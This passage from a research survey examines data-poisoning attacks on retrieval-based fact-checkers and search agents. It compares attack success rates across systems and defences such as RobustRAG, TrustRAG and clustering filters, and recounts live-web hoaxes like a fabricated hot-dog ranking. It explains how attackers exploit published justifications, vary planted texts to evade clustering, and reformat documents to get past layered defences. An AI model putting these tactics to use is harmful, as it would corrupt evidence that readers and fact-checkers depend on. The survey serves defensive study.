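Splitting claims did protect against PoisonedRAG. At the 8% rate, the share of verdicts the attack reversed was 12 to 15 percentage points lower on the agentic systems than on the simple one. Most of that advantage disappeared against the tailored attack. At 1%, the three systems were within four points of one another, and at 8% the agentic systems were only two to six points better than the simple one. Each system was tested on its own set of about 270 claims, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

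The agentic systems look somewhat safer if every wrong verdict counts as an error. At 1%, the tailored attack caused errors on 68% of the simple system's claims and 56% of DEFAME's. The simple system's extra errors were verdicts such as "not enough evidence", which would be less useful to an attacker who wants a false claim to pass.

PoisonedRAG also gained less from extra documents. On DEFAME, it reversed 45.0% of verdicts at a poisoning rate of 4% and 42.4% at 8%, while the tailored attack kept improving because its texts covered different questions. PoisonedRAG needed a rate of 16%, about 130 texts per claim, to match what the tailored attack achieved at 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact. At 0.1%, which allows at most one planted text per claim, the tailored attack still had the highest success rate of the attacks tested.

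Some of these reversals may not have been caused by the attack. The researchers kept only claims that each system had judged correctly, then ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run. A few verdicts would probably have changed in a second run on clean evidence, but the paper doesn't report how many. Even the crudest attack, which plants little more than the claim itself or its denial, reversed 15% to 24% of verdicts at 1%. For what appears to be the same PoisonedRAG test on DEFAME, the main results also give 33.5% while an appendix gives 25.2%, so the tailored attack's lead is uncertain by several points.

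### Why a quarter of the evidence was enough

At the 1% rate, planted text made up 25.4% of what InFact retrieved, compared with about two thirds for the other two systems. The attack still reversed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts, slightly more than for either of the others, so measuring retrieval alone would have made InFact look by far the safest of the three.

The share of planted texts is probably low because InFact runs many searches. If it asks ten questions and reads five texts for each, it reads fifty texts, and eight planted texts, each retrieved once, would be 16% of them. The simple system reads only five texts, all of which could be planted. The share is an average over all the questions, so it can be low even if most of the evidence on one important question is false.

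One of the researchers' own tests supports this, showing that it matters which questions the planted texts answer. When they spread the texts evenly over the questions instead of concentrating them on the important ones, the planted share of InFact's evidence hardly changed, from 25.4% to 24.8%, but the rate of reversed verdicts fell from 46.0% to 33.6%.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same change lowered the success rate by nine points on the simple system, which asks no separate questions. Texts on the central point of a dispute may be more convincing than texts on side issues, no matter how the system searches.

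### What a published justification gives away

Fact-checkers publish justifications so that readers can see why a claim is false and check the sources. *DEFAME* (2024) introduced a system of the same name and presents its detailed reports as a main feature. People who compared these reports with GPT-4o's answers preferred the reports. But attackers can also use a justification to learn which facts the verdict depends on. *Fact2Fiction* gives the example of a claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening. The system's justification makes it obvious that the verdict depends much more on what the bill says than on how the public reacted.

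The attack uses justifications to plan the content of its false answers and to decide which questions get the most texts. The researchers removed one of these uses at a time. At the 1% rate, writing the false answers without the justification reduced the attack's effectiveness by only 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact. Allocating texts without it reduced effectiveness by 7.8 and 12.4 points, which left the attack at most about a point better than PoisonedRAG on either system. With 66 texts per claim, using the justification to allocate texts added only three or four points, because the attacker had enough texts to cover every question.

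Justifications are most useful to an attacker who can plant only a few documents, which is the most realistic case on the open web. The researchers did not test an attacker with no access to the justification, so the total benefit of seeing it is unknown. An attacker might also get much of the same information elsewhere, since professional fact-checkers often publish long articles explaining why a claim is false, and the importance of a question is often clear from the claim.

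If a fact-checker withheld its justifications, readers could no longer catch a verdict that relies on a dubious page. Even with a justification, a reader who follows the link to a source may see nothing wrong. According to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a website can recognise requests from a research agent and show it a false page while showing human visitors a clean one. A system could guard against this by saving a copy of each page it reads and publishing the copy with its verdict.

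### Rewording the claim and clustering the evidence

One of the defences the researchers tested at the 1% rate was to check a paraphrase of the claim after the attacker had prepared texts for the original. The tailored attack's success rate fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. PoisonedRAG's rate hardly changed, which left the two attacks within about five percentage points of each other. A paraphrase makes the same factual claims, so a fact-checker is likely to ask much the same questions about it. Similarly, Abdelnabi and Fritz found that rewording FEVER claims barely weakened their attacks.

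Clustering worked better. It sorts the retrieved texts into two groups by similarity and discards the tighter group, on the assumption that texts written for one attack resemble one another. The reversal rates were:

| System | Attack | No defence | Paraphrased claim | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
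| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

The paper's conclusion that current defences are ineffective against the tailored attack is too strong, since a filter cut the attack's success by about 40%. The attack survived the filter better than PoisonedRAG did, probably because texts about different questions are less alike. The filter also seems to have done some harm. On DEFAME under the tailored attack, the share of claims with a wrong verdict other than a reversal rose from 13% to 21% with the filter, perhaps because it discarded genuine texts that agreed with one another. The researchers did not report how the filter affects accuracy on clean evidence, which anyone running a fact-checker would need to know before using it.

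### Agents that stop searching too early

InFact and DEFAME searched fixed stores in these tests. General search agents work similarly, but they search the web and choose how many searches to run before answering a question. Several groups have tested them on false pages since 2025. Most of the tasks are not fact-checks, but the tests show more clearly how an agent behaves after reading something false.

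In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable page to genuine Google results for 300 ordinary questions and counted how often a search agent's answer caused the intended harm. The pages covered five kinds of risk, including misinformation, advertising and hidden commands. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 90.5% for an agent that searched once with the user's question, 77.8% for one that could search up to three times, and 57.4% for a "deep research" design that splits the question, searches and reviews the results before answering.

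The extra steps were much better at stopping hidden commands than at stopping misinformation. Between the first design and the last, the success rate of hidden commands fell from 88.9% to 9.4%, while that of misinformation fell from 96.7% to 77.2%. This fits Schlichtkrull's argument that attacks by content are harder to defend against.

The deep-research design may have been safer for some reason other than splitting the question. Dong and colleagues tested the two multi-search designs with limits of three, six and nine searches, then ran them again with an instruction to use every search allowed.

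| Design | Use of allowance | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | Agent decides | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Repeated search | Forced | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research | Agent decides | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research | Forced | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

A larger search allowance did not help the simpler agent when it could choose when to stop, because it usually stopped early. When forced to use all its searches, it became safer than the deep-research design. The number of searches an agent makes therefore seems to matter more than whether it splits the question.

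The experiment favours extra searching, though, because only the first search returned the unreliable page. On the real web, later searches may return more false pages. *FORGE* (2026) points out that a false document found early can change what a research agent searches for next, and so lead it to more planted evidence. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that research agents repeatedly draw on the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for different questions on a topic. Text added to one such page can affect many answers, and the attacker doesn't need to know how users will phrase their questions. An agentic verifier that runs ten searches on a topic might retrieve the same altered page several times and count the repeats as agreement.

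Dong and colleagues also kept only test cases in which the unreliable page had already misled an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the rates are higher than they would be for a random set of bad pages. However, the researchers did not ask for persuasive pages, and they say that stealthier ones could be more dangerous.

### When the truth takes more work than the falsehood

*DRNoise* (2026) presents 100 tasks whose answers an agent can find only by combining records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent must match a list of suppliers with certificate dates and delivery logs, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers added one ordinary-looking document, such as a trade review, that names the wrong supplier.

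| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that became the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task after the false document was added to the collection, down from 7.1. In all 100 tasks it retrieved both the false document and at least one true record, but it collected a complete set of records for only 16 tasks, down from 45.

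GPT-5.4 could usually weigh the evidence correctly when it had all of it. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model every relevant record along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly, compared with 12 in a run with the normal search. Most failures therefore came from ending the search once a document offered a direct answer. But in two of the runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after retrieving records that contradicted it.

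Replacing one set of records with a report that plainly stated the true answer raised accuracy from 12 to 63. For a fact-checker, the report is like an existing debunk of a claim, and the records are like the statistics and official documents a journalist would use to write one. An agent that has to work from primary sources is much easier to mislead, and these may be the only sources available for a new rumour.

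Instructions also helped, and more specific ones helped more. A general instruction to verify evidence raised accuracy from 12 to 28, while two instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers note that these two instructions were written with knowledge of the attack. A fact-checking organisation could still adopt such a rule, because journalists ordinarily prefer primary records. The rule would fail if the attacker forged the records.

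A false document often misled GPT-5.4 even when its source had little apparent authority. On tasks it had previously solved, the model gave the planted answer 84% of the time when the document was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report, and 54% when it was a hedged post on an anonymous forum. The forum post was retrieved in 99 of the 100 runs, so the rate was lower because the model trusted it less.

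### Confidence and checking

The agents that Shah and Ozgur tested in the invented worlds described earlier could have noticed that the false claim usually appeared in only one article. Their instructions were also to be sceptical and compare sources. Even so, GPT-5 made almost the same number of tool calls per question when a false article topped its first results (6.6) as when none did (6.5).

One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. A false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read the false article, made no further searches and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure. More searching would have helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 needed to weigh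 the articles it had already read.

The agents' confidence also stayed high when they were wrong, so designers can't rely on sending only low-confidence verdicts to a human. The evidence covers only OpenAI models up to GPT-5, and the confidence of newer models may match their accuracy better.

People answering 50 of the questions through the same search interface got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. The same participants seem to have answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. The result shows that a careful reader could find the answers, but the test was too small and too favourable to the participants to measure how much better people are than agents.

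In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often agents check what they read. They invented product brands, added 770 pages promoting them to 72,039 genuine web pages, and asked ten agents 120 shopping questions. They counted an agent as checking only if it searched for independent information on the invented brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written. With ordinary instructions, agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they saw a planted page. A warning about manipulated content raised the figure to 17%.

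With the warning, 23 runs included a proper check after the agent had already accepted the invented brand, and in 17 of these the agent dropped it. The sample is small, but it conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that checking rarely led agents to correct themselves. The larger problem was that so few agents checked at all.

They also varied how convincing the pages were. The plainest pages only praised the brand, while the most elaborate added ratings, certificates and user reports that made the same claim appear independently supported. With the warning in place, agents recommended the brand in 28.6% of runs with the plain pages and 38.6% with the elaborate ones, although they checked equally often. The invented brands resemble claims in a data void, since no genuine page contradicts them. An agent has to notice that no independent source mentions the product, which is harder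 than noticing a contradiction.

### Whether stronger models resist better

DEFAME's vulnerability to the tailored attack depended heavily on the model it ran on. At the 1% rate, the attack reversed 42.4% of verdicts when DEFAME ran on GPT-4o-mini, 24.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% on DeepSeek-V3. At 8%, it reversed 63.6%, 46.0% and 46.6%. The attack's lead over PoisonedRAG at 1% also shrank to three or four percentage points on Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Better models also help attackers. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted texts and DEFAME stayed on GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8%.

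Dong and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 and earlier and found that those that reason at length before answering were generally harder to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with repeated search was the safest combination, with an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-4.1-mini with repeated search. GPT-5 with repeated search never obeyed a hidden command, but false statements still misled it.

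The 2026 results are less encouraging. The next table gives the share of runs in which each of six agents, out of the ten Bi and colleagues tested, recommended an invented brand after seeing a planted page.

| Model | Plain pages | Elaborate pages | Plain pages, with warning | Elaborate pages, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
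| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 53.1% | 64.5% | 26.6% | 48.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

The weakest models were the easiest to fool, but among the better ones, more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. When the pages were elaborate, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the invented brand about half the time, more often than Kimi K3 or the much smaller Qwen3.8. The warning helped Kimi K3 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. A mild endorsement such as "worth considering" counted as a failure. Each rate seems to rest on only about 60 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

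Letting a model reason for longer had a clearer effect. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 recommended invented brands 9 to 20 points less often with extended reasoning on than with it off. Searching in steps also helped somewhat in these tests. Bi and colleagues compared the two models with versions that had to answer at once from the top pages of a single search. The stepwise agents recommended the brand less often, even when both versions had seen planted pages.

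Accuracy on clean evidence doesn't predict resistance to poisoned evidence. In *DRNoise*, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more of the original tasks than GPT-5.4, but the false document misled it on nearly all of them. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) reports a similar result for documents that are true but answer a slightly different question. Adding them lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average across 12 combinations of model and test. On one test, Gemini 3 Flash and Tongyi Deep Research were about equally accurate without these documents. The added documents appeared in both models' search results in all 100 runs, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from which search results they open, before they weigh any evidence.

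## Voting and filtering defences, and what can be proved about them

When a verifier reads ten documents together, one persuasive document can change how it interprets the other nine. The isolate-then-aggregate design prevents this by having the model answer from each document separately and combining the answers with a fixed rule. A planted document can then affect only the answer drawn from it, however well it is written. The voting defence that Yikang Pan and colleagues tried on question answering worked similarly, with groups of ten passages. Later researchers noticed that this design also limits how much harm a given number of planted documents can do, and that the limit can be calculated in advance.

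### Counting votes

Suppose a fact-checker reads ten documents one at a time and takes a majority vote. Seven support the true verdict, one supports the false verdict, and two support neither, so the true verdict leads by six votes. Each document an attacker plants can cut that lead by up to two, by displacing a document that supports the true verdict and adding a vote for the false one. The majority is therefore safe only if its lead is more than twice the number of planted documents.

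| Planted documents | True votes | False votes | Silent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | True verdict |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | True verdict |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | True verdict |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Tie |

If only one of the ten documents addresses the claim, the margin is one vote. A single planted document then wins by one vote to none if it displaces the true document, and ties if it displaces one of the other nine. The same voting rule therefore protects a claim only when several documents cover it.

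### RobustRAG and its guarantee

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, turned this kind of counting into a formal guarantee. They describe their system, RobustRAG, as the first defence with certified robustness against planted passages. Their guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything about the system and can insert up to k′ passages, with any content and at any position, into the k passages retrieved. For a given question with reference answer a, the defence is τ-robust if

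M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that such an attacker could cause

where M is a score for the quality of the response. In question answering M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so τ = 1 means that no choice of k′ passages can make the answer wrong. The certified accuracy is the share of questions for which τ = 1. An attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas this figure also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

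For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Inserted passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the top k − k′ genuine passages always survive. If the leading answer among them is ahead by more than k′ votes, the attacker cannot overturn it. This is the bound from the example, adjusted for which passages drop out. If the two silent documents in the example rank last, three planted documents leave the vote at six to four, and a fourth is needed to force a tie. The rule of twice the number planted assumes the worst case, in which every document pushed out had voted for the truth.

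Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write the final answer from only the keywords whose counts pass a threshold. Certifying a question means working out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold, generating the answer for every possible combination of them, and taking the worst one. The other version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each next word when it reads each passage alone.

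The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on 100 questions per set, with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. RealtimeQA's questions are about recent news.

| Questions | Combining rule | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
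| RealtimeQA, short answers | Next-word probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Next-word probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The certified figures are lower bounds. Under a PoisonedRAG-style attack, the keyword version answered 64% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly, compared with the guaranteed 34%. The guarantee weakens as more passages are planted and reaches zero when five out of ten are planted.

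In these tests the defence barely reduced clean accuracy. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in *TrustRAG*, where they tested the keyword version on benchmark collections without any attack. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA. They were promoting a rival defence, but there are good reasons for the gap. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one page, a case that Xiang and colleagues left for later work. The Natural Questions collection seldom holds more than one or two passages with the answer, whereas several Google results often repeat it.

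Measurements of running time also differ. Xiang and colleagues found that it was 1.2 to 3.7 times that of an undefended system, while Zhou and colleagues found that it was 11 to 12 times. The shorter times probably depend on running the separate readings in parallel.

### Whether the assumptions hold for fact-checking

Fact-checking suits this design better than question answering in one respect. A verdict is one of a few fixed labels, so a plain majority vote works, and RobustRAG had by far its highest certified accuracy in that setting. However, Xiang and colleagues did not test it on claims, and the guarantee depends on conditions that claims often don't meet.

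The guarantee holds only if at most k′ planted documents reach the top-k, and an attacker may exceed that limit even when planted documents are a tiny share of the corpus. The retriever in the *ADMIT* tests found nearly all the passages planted for each claim. Xiang and colleagues justify a small k′ by arguing that an attacker would struggle to control most of the top results in a web search. That is reasonable for a widely reported claim, but much less so when a fact-checker searches its own document store with a public encoder, or when the attacker has written most of the pages about a rumour.

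Reading each document separately also fails when no single document settles the claim. For example, neither of the two pages behind the Rodney King claim would produce a vote on its own. Putting adjacent passages into groups of three helps. With another model, Mistral 7B, the next-word version lost seven points of clean accuracy on RealtimeQA, and grouping removed that loss. But ten passages then make only four groups, so two planted passages in different groups can produce a two-two tie. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each. For a fact-checker, each vote would need its own safe margin, and an attacker could choose the question with the fewest true documents.

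The third condition is a supply of true documents, and it is the hardest to meet. Xiang and colleagues say the problem can be solved only when useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted relevant texts in the top five for Natural Questions, most questions had fewer than three. If two documents support the true answer and three give no answer, one planted document can force a tie by replacing a true one. RobustRAG's keyword rule has a similar weakness. With its default settings, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting documents that give none, and never requires more than three appearances. If five or fewer documents give an answer, a keyword from one planted document passes.

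A designer could count silent documents as votes for "not enough information". In the example with one true document and nine silent ones, the silent documents would then heavily outvote both a planted document and the true one. The fact-checker would never give a definite verdict on thinly covered claims, so an attacker could not reverse one.

Voting also counts documents without checking where they got their information. If forty genuine news sites copy one mistaken report, they outvote a correct report even without an attacker.

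Finally, the certificate is measured on a test set. Computing it requires the correct answer and a clean list of passages, which a fact-checker working on a new claim does not have. With a simple majority vote, however, the retrieved documents can be enough to show that poisoning did not change the verdict. If the winning margin among them is more than twice k′, replacing any k′ of them with the documents they displaced could not have changed the winner. A fact-checker could therefore report that two planted documents could not have changed a verdict with a margin of six, without knowing whether any were planted.

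### Later guarantees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or probabilities. As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each document separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradiction. The system keeps the largest group of documents in which no two answers contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents, and the main model reads that group together. Two pages that each hold half the evidence would probably both be kept, since neither contradicts the other.

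If the contradiction checker never errs and fewer than half the documents are planted, the surviving group is exactly the genuine documents. With an imperfect checker, the proof allows at most a fifth of the documents to be planted, and the probability that a planted document survives shrinks exponentially as the list grows. The proof also limits the checker's error rates. For ten documents with two planted, one permitted combination is a checker that wrongly reports contradictions between genuine documents less than about 6% of the time and misses contradictions with planted ones less than about 14% of the time. Longer lists require more accuracy, and for twenty documents with four planted, the 6% limit falls to 3%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different,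 so they don't prove that the checker is too inaccurate, but they give little reason to think it is accurate enough.

The proof also assumes that nearly every genuine document contradicts a planted one, but silent documents don't. With one true document, eight silent and one planted, the true and the planted document can each form a consistent group of nine with the silent ones, and the choice between the groups depends on the ranking. Shen and colleagues trust the ranking because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, whereas Xiang and colleagues don't rely on it because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a fact-checker that uses Google, but if the fact-checker ranks a stored collection by similarity to the claim, the ranking measures only relevance, and planted documents usually score well on that.

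In 2026 the guarantees moved from answers to numerical representations of text. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, give a separate language model the question alone and then with each document, and record how each document shifts the model's internal state. They subtract the shift that all the documents share, find the centre of what remains with a method that a minority cannot drag far (the geometric median), and keep at most about half the documents, those that fit the consensus best. They prove that this leaves only genuine documents if three conditions hold:

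- planted documents are fewer than half of those retrieved;
- the genuine documents produce similar shifts;
- every planted document lies at least a minimum distance from every genuine one.

The last condition assumes much of what a defender would like to know. Quan and colleagues say they don't claim it holds for every false document, although they write elsewhere that a false assertion leaves a trace that rewriting the text cannot erase. The second condition is also doubtful for fact-checking, because genuine sources on a disputed claim often disagree.

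*PRA-RAG* (2026) proves an upper limit on how far planted texts can move the combined meaning of the retrieved set. This is a weaker guarantee than an unchanged answer, because a sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for the retrieval stage to withstand a fixed number of planted documents. Limiting how many planted documents are retrieved would keep k′ small, as RobustRAG assumes.

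### Filters that look for suspicious documents

Filters try to remove planted documents before the model reads them. Most have no guarantee, but unlike voting, they can work even when planted documents are in the majority. Perplexity filters catch garbled text but miss fluent text, so newer filters look for signs of coordination. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), like the clustering filter in the tests on agentic verifiers, relies on planted texts resembling one another. It drops documents whose embeddings lie too close to a cluster's centre.

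TrustRAG, by Zhou and colleagues, sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by embedding and checks whether either is suspiciously tight. It also measures word overlap within the group, to avoid discarding genuine documents placed with a single planted one. In a second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, discards what conflicts, and chooses which source to rely on. The table gives the success rate of PoisonedRAG against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

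| Planted documents | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against one planted document, because a single document has nothing to cluster with. The second stage handles that case, largely by relying on what the model learned in training. With five planted documents, the full system still answered 83% of questions correctly. Nothing true was left in the retrieved list, so those answers must have come from training. The same model scored 70% when simply asked the questions, so the way TrustRAG elicits its knowledge seems to matter too. Natural Questions covers facts that probably appeared many times in a language model's training data. On a claim about last week's events, the second stage would have little to compare the documents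 with, so a fact-checker would have to rely on the clustering.

The token-influence detector by Chen and colleagues, from June 2026, checks whether several documents push the model towards the same answer. For each document, it calculates which words do most to make the model begin an answer with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same word or phrase ranks among the five most influential in at least four documents, the detector repeats the calculation with that phrase as the predicted output, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across documents. It also identifies the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and over 70% on HotpotQA. On most models it takes around a second per question. It needs the model's gradients, so a fact-checker that uses a commercial model through an API could not run it on that model.

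The detector's thresholds trade missed attacks against false alarms. One setting catches more than 90% of attacks on nearly every model, and another keeps false alarms below 8%. If one claim in a hundred is under attack, the balanced setting, which has a 13% false-alarm rate, would raise about 14 alarms per hundred claims, fewer than one of them real. About 40% of its false alarms flagged the correct answer, which genuine documents had agreed on. Chen and colleagues tested the detector only against PoisonedRAG, with five documents planted and five retrieved, so the recurrence it looks for was as strong as possible.

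### Planted sets that don't resemble one another

Clustering, and to some extent token tracing, depends on the planted documents being alike. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on planted documents written in varied styles, and the attack succeeded on at most 9% of questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Divide and Doubt*, September 2026) got a different result with planted sets that were deliberately diverse and included a document casting doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They planted five documents per question in the full HotpotQA collection of 5.2 million passages, and the system retrieved five. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three open models, for an attacker without access to the retriever. An attack counted as successful only if the system's answer contained the false answer and left out the true one.

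| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| Filter on perplexity and similarity to the question | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |

The clustering defences had looked almost perfect against the older attack but lost much of that advantage against the newer one. When the attacker had access to the retriever's gradients, attack success rates rose to 36% against TrustRAG and 38% against SeCon-RAG. In a related test, about 90% of the diverse planted documents that the retriever found also passed the clustering filter, compared with 43% when the researchers dropped the limits on shared wording. Those limits barely changed the attack's success against an undefended system. Clustering had also worked less well in the earlier test on agentic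 verifiers, when the texts answered different questions. TrustRAG still prevented most attacks, but it is unclear how much of that came from its clustering and how much from the models' memory.

The table shows little about how diversity affects the voting defences, because they failed just as badly against PoisonedRAG. Five planted documents can fill a list of five, and no one claims that a method relying on an honest majority works in that case. The results therefore don't contradict the proofs of Xiang or Shen and their colleagues, but they do show that such proofs offer little protection to a system whose retriever lets the attacker fill the list. RAGDefender, the lightweight filter from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), gave no protection in this setting either, although its developers designed it for this kind of attack.

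The experiment used 100 questions per dataset and no commercial models. On Natural Questions, the new attack beat PoisonedRAG by an average of 6.5 points across all nine configurations, compared with 14 on HotpotQA, and PoisonedRAG did better in a third of the comparisons. Against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, however, the new attack did better than PoisonedRAG with every model on both datasets.

An attacker who adapts can still get past several defences combined. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence that its own developers tested on the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions. It cut the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG documents from 79% to 1%. But two small formatting changes, which required no new false text, got all 500 planted documents past the first layer. These documents then succeeded slightly more often against the defended system (62%) than against an undefended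 one (56%).

The developers also derived that the system should hold as long as planted text made up less than half of what it retrieved. They measured the boundary at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, and withdrew their proposed formula for it. The defence consults a panel and treats agreement as a sign that an answer is sound, but in their tests agreement was highest where the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

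## Field tests with false pages planted on the live web

Nearly all the experiments described so far bypassed a search engine's indexing and ranking, because the researchers added the false text to the collection themselves. Few researchers have tested those steps on the live web, partly because the public can also read any false pages they publish. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), for example, used a mock search service and published nothing online. But a journalist, a medical researcher and a university group have each published invented facts online and then asked commercial AI systems about them.

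### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a ranking on his personal website of technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He placed himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear. Preparation took 20 minutes, according to Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă*, a Romanian news report. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the subject.

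According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews copied Germain's page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. It may have treated the page as unreliable or never retrieved it. Germain saw only the final answers, so his test can't show which explanation is correct.

He chose a very easy subject. Gizmodo found practically no searches for it in Google's data, and presumably no other page contradicted his. Some answers mentioned that the ranking might be a joke, so he added a sentence saying it was not satire. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* reports that the chatbots then treated it as true. His edit resembles an attack in which someone reads a fact-checker's justification and rewrites the planted text to answer it. But chatbots give varying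 answers to the same question, and the accounts don't report how often he asked before and after the edit, so the edit may not have caused the change.

### Repeat attempts and Google's response

Germain wrote a second page, about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. While interviewing him for Scientific American, Kendra Pierre-Louis typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google, and the AI Overview named two of his officers. This is better evidence than his own searches because someone else ran the search, though her wording was probably close to the page's title.

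Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider was less successful. She published an article about a later, also fictional contest in Paris and ranked herself first, but the AI system she asked still named Germain as champion. He thinks several blog posts and his own BBC article had given his page more weight, even though the BBC article said the claim was false.

When Gizmodo asked which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview answered that none were known for it. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it dismissed Germain's title as the product of a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and to later coverage. Gizmodo took the new answers as a sign that the companies had intervened. But the links suggest that news stories about the hoax may have supplied the contrary evidence that was missing at first,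 in which case a rumour that nobody debunks would not be corrected in the same way.

Germain says that Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google revised its spam policy. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the new wording clarifies that existing rules also apply to AI-generated answers and adds no new rules. Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate those answers, and says that offending sites may rank lower or not appear in its results. Google uses automated detection and, where needed, human review.

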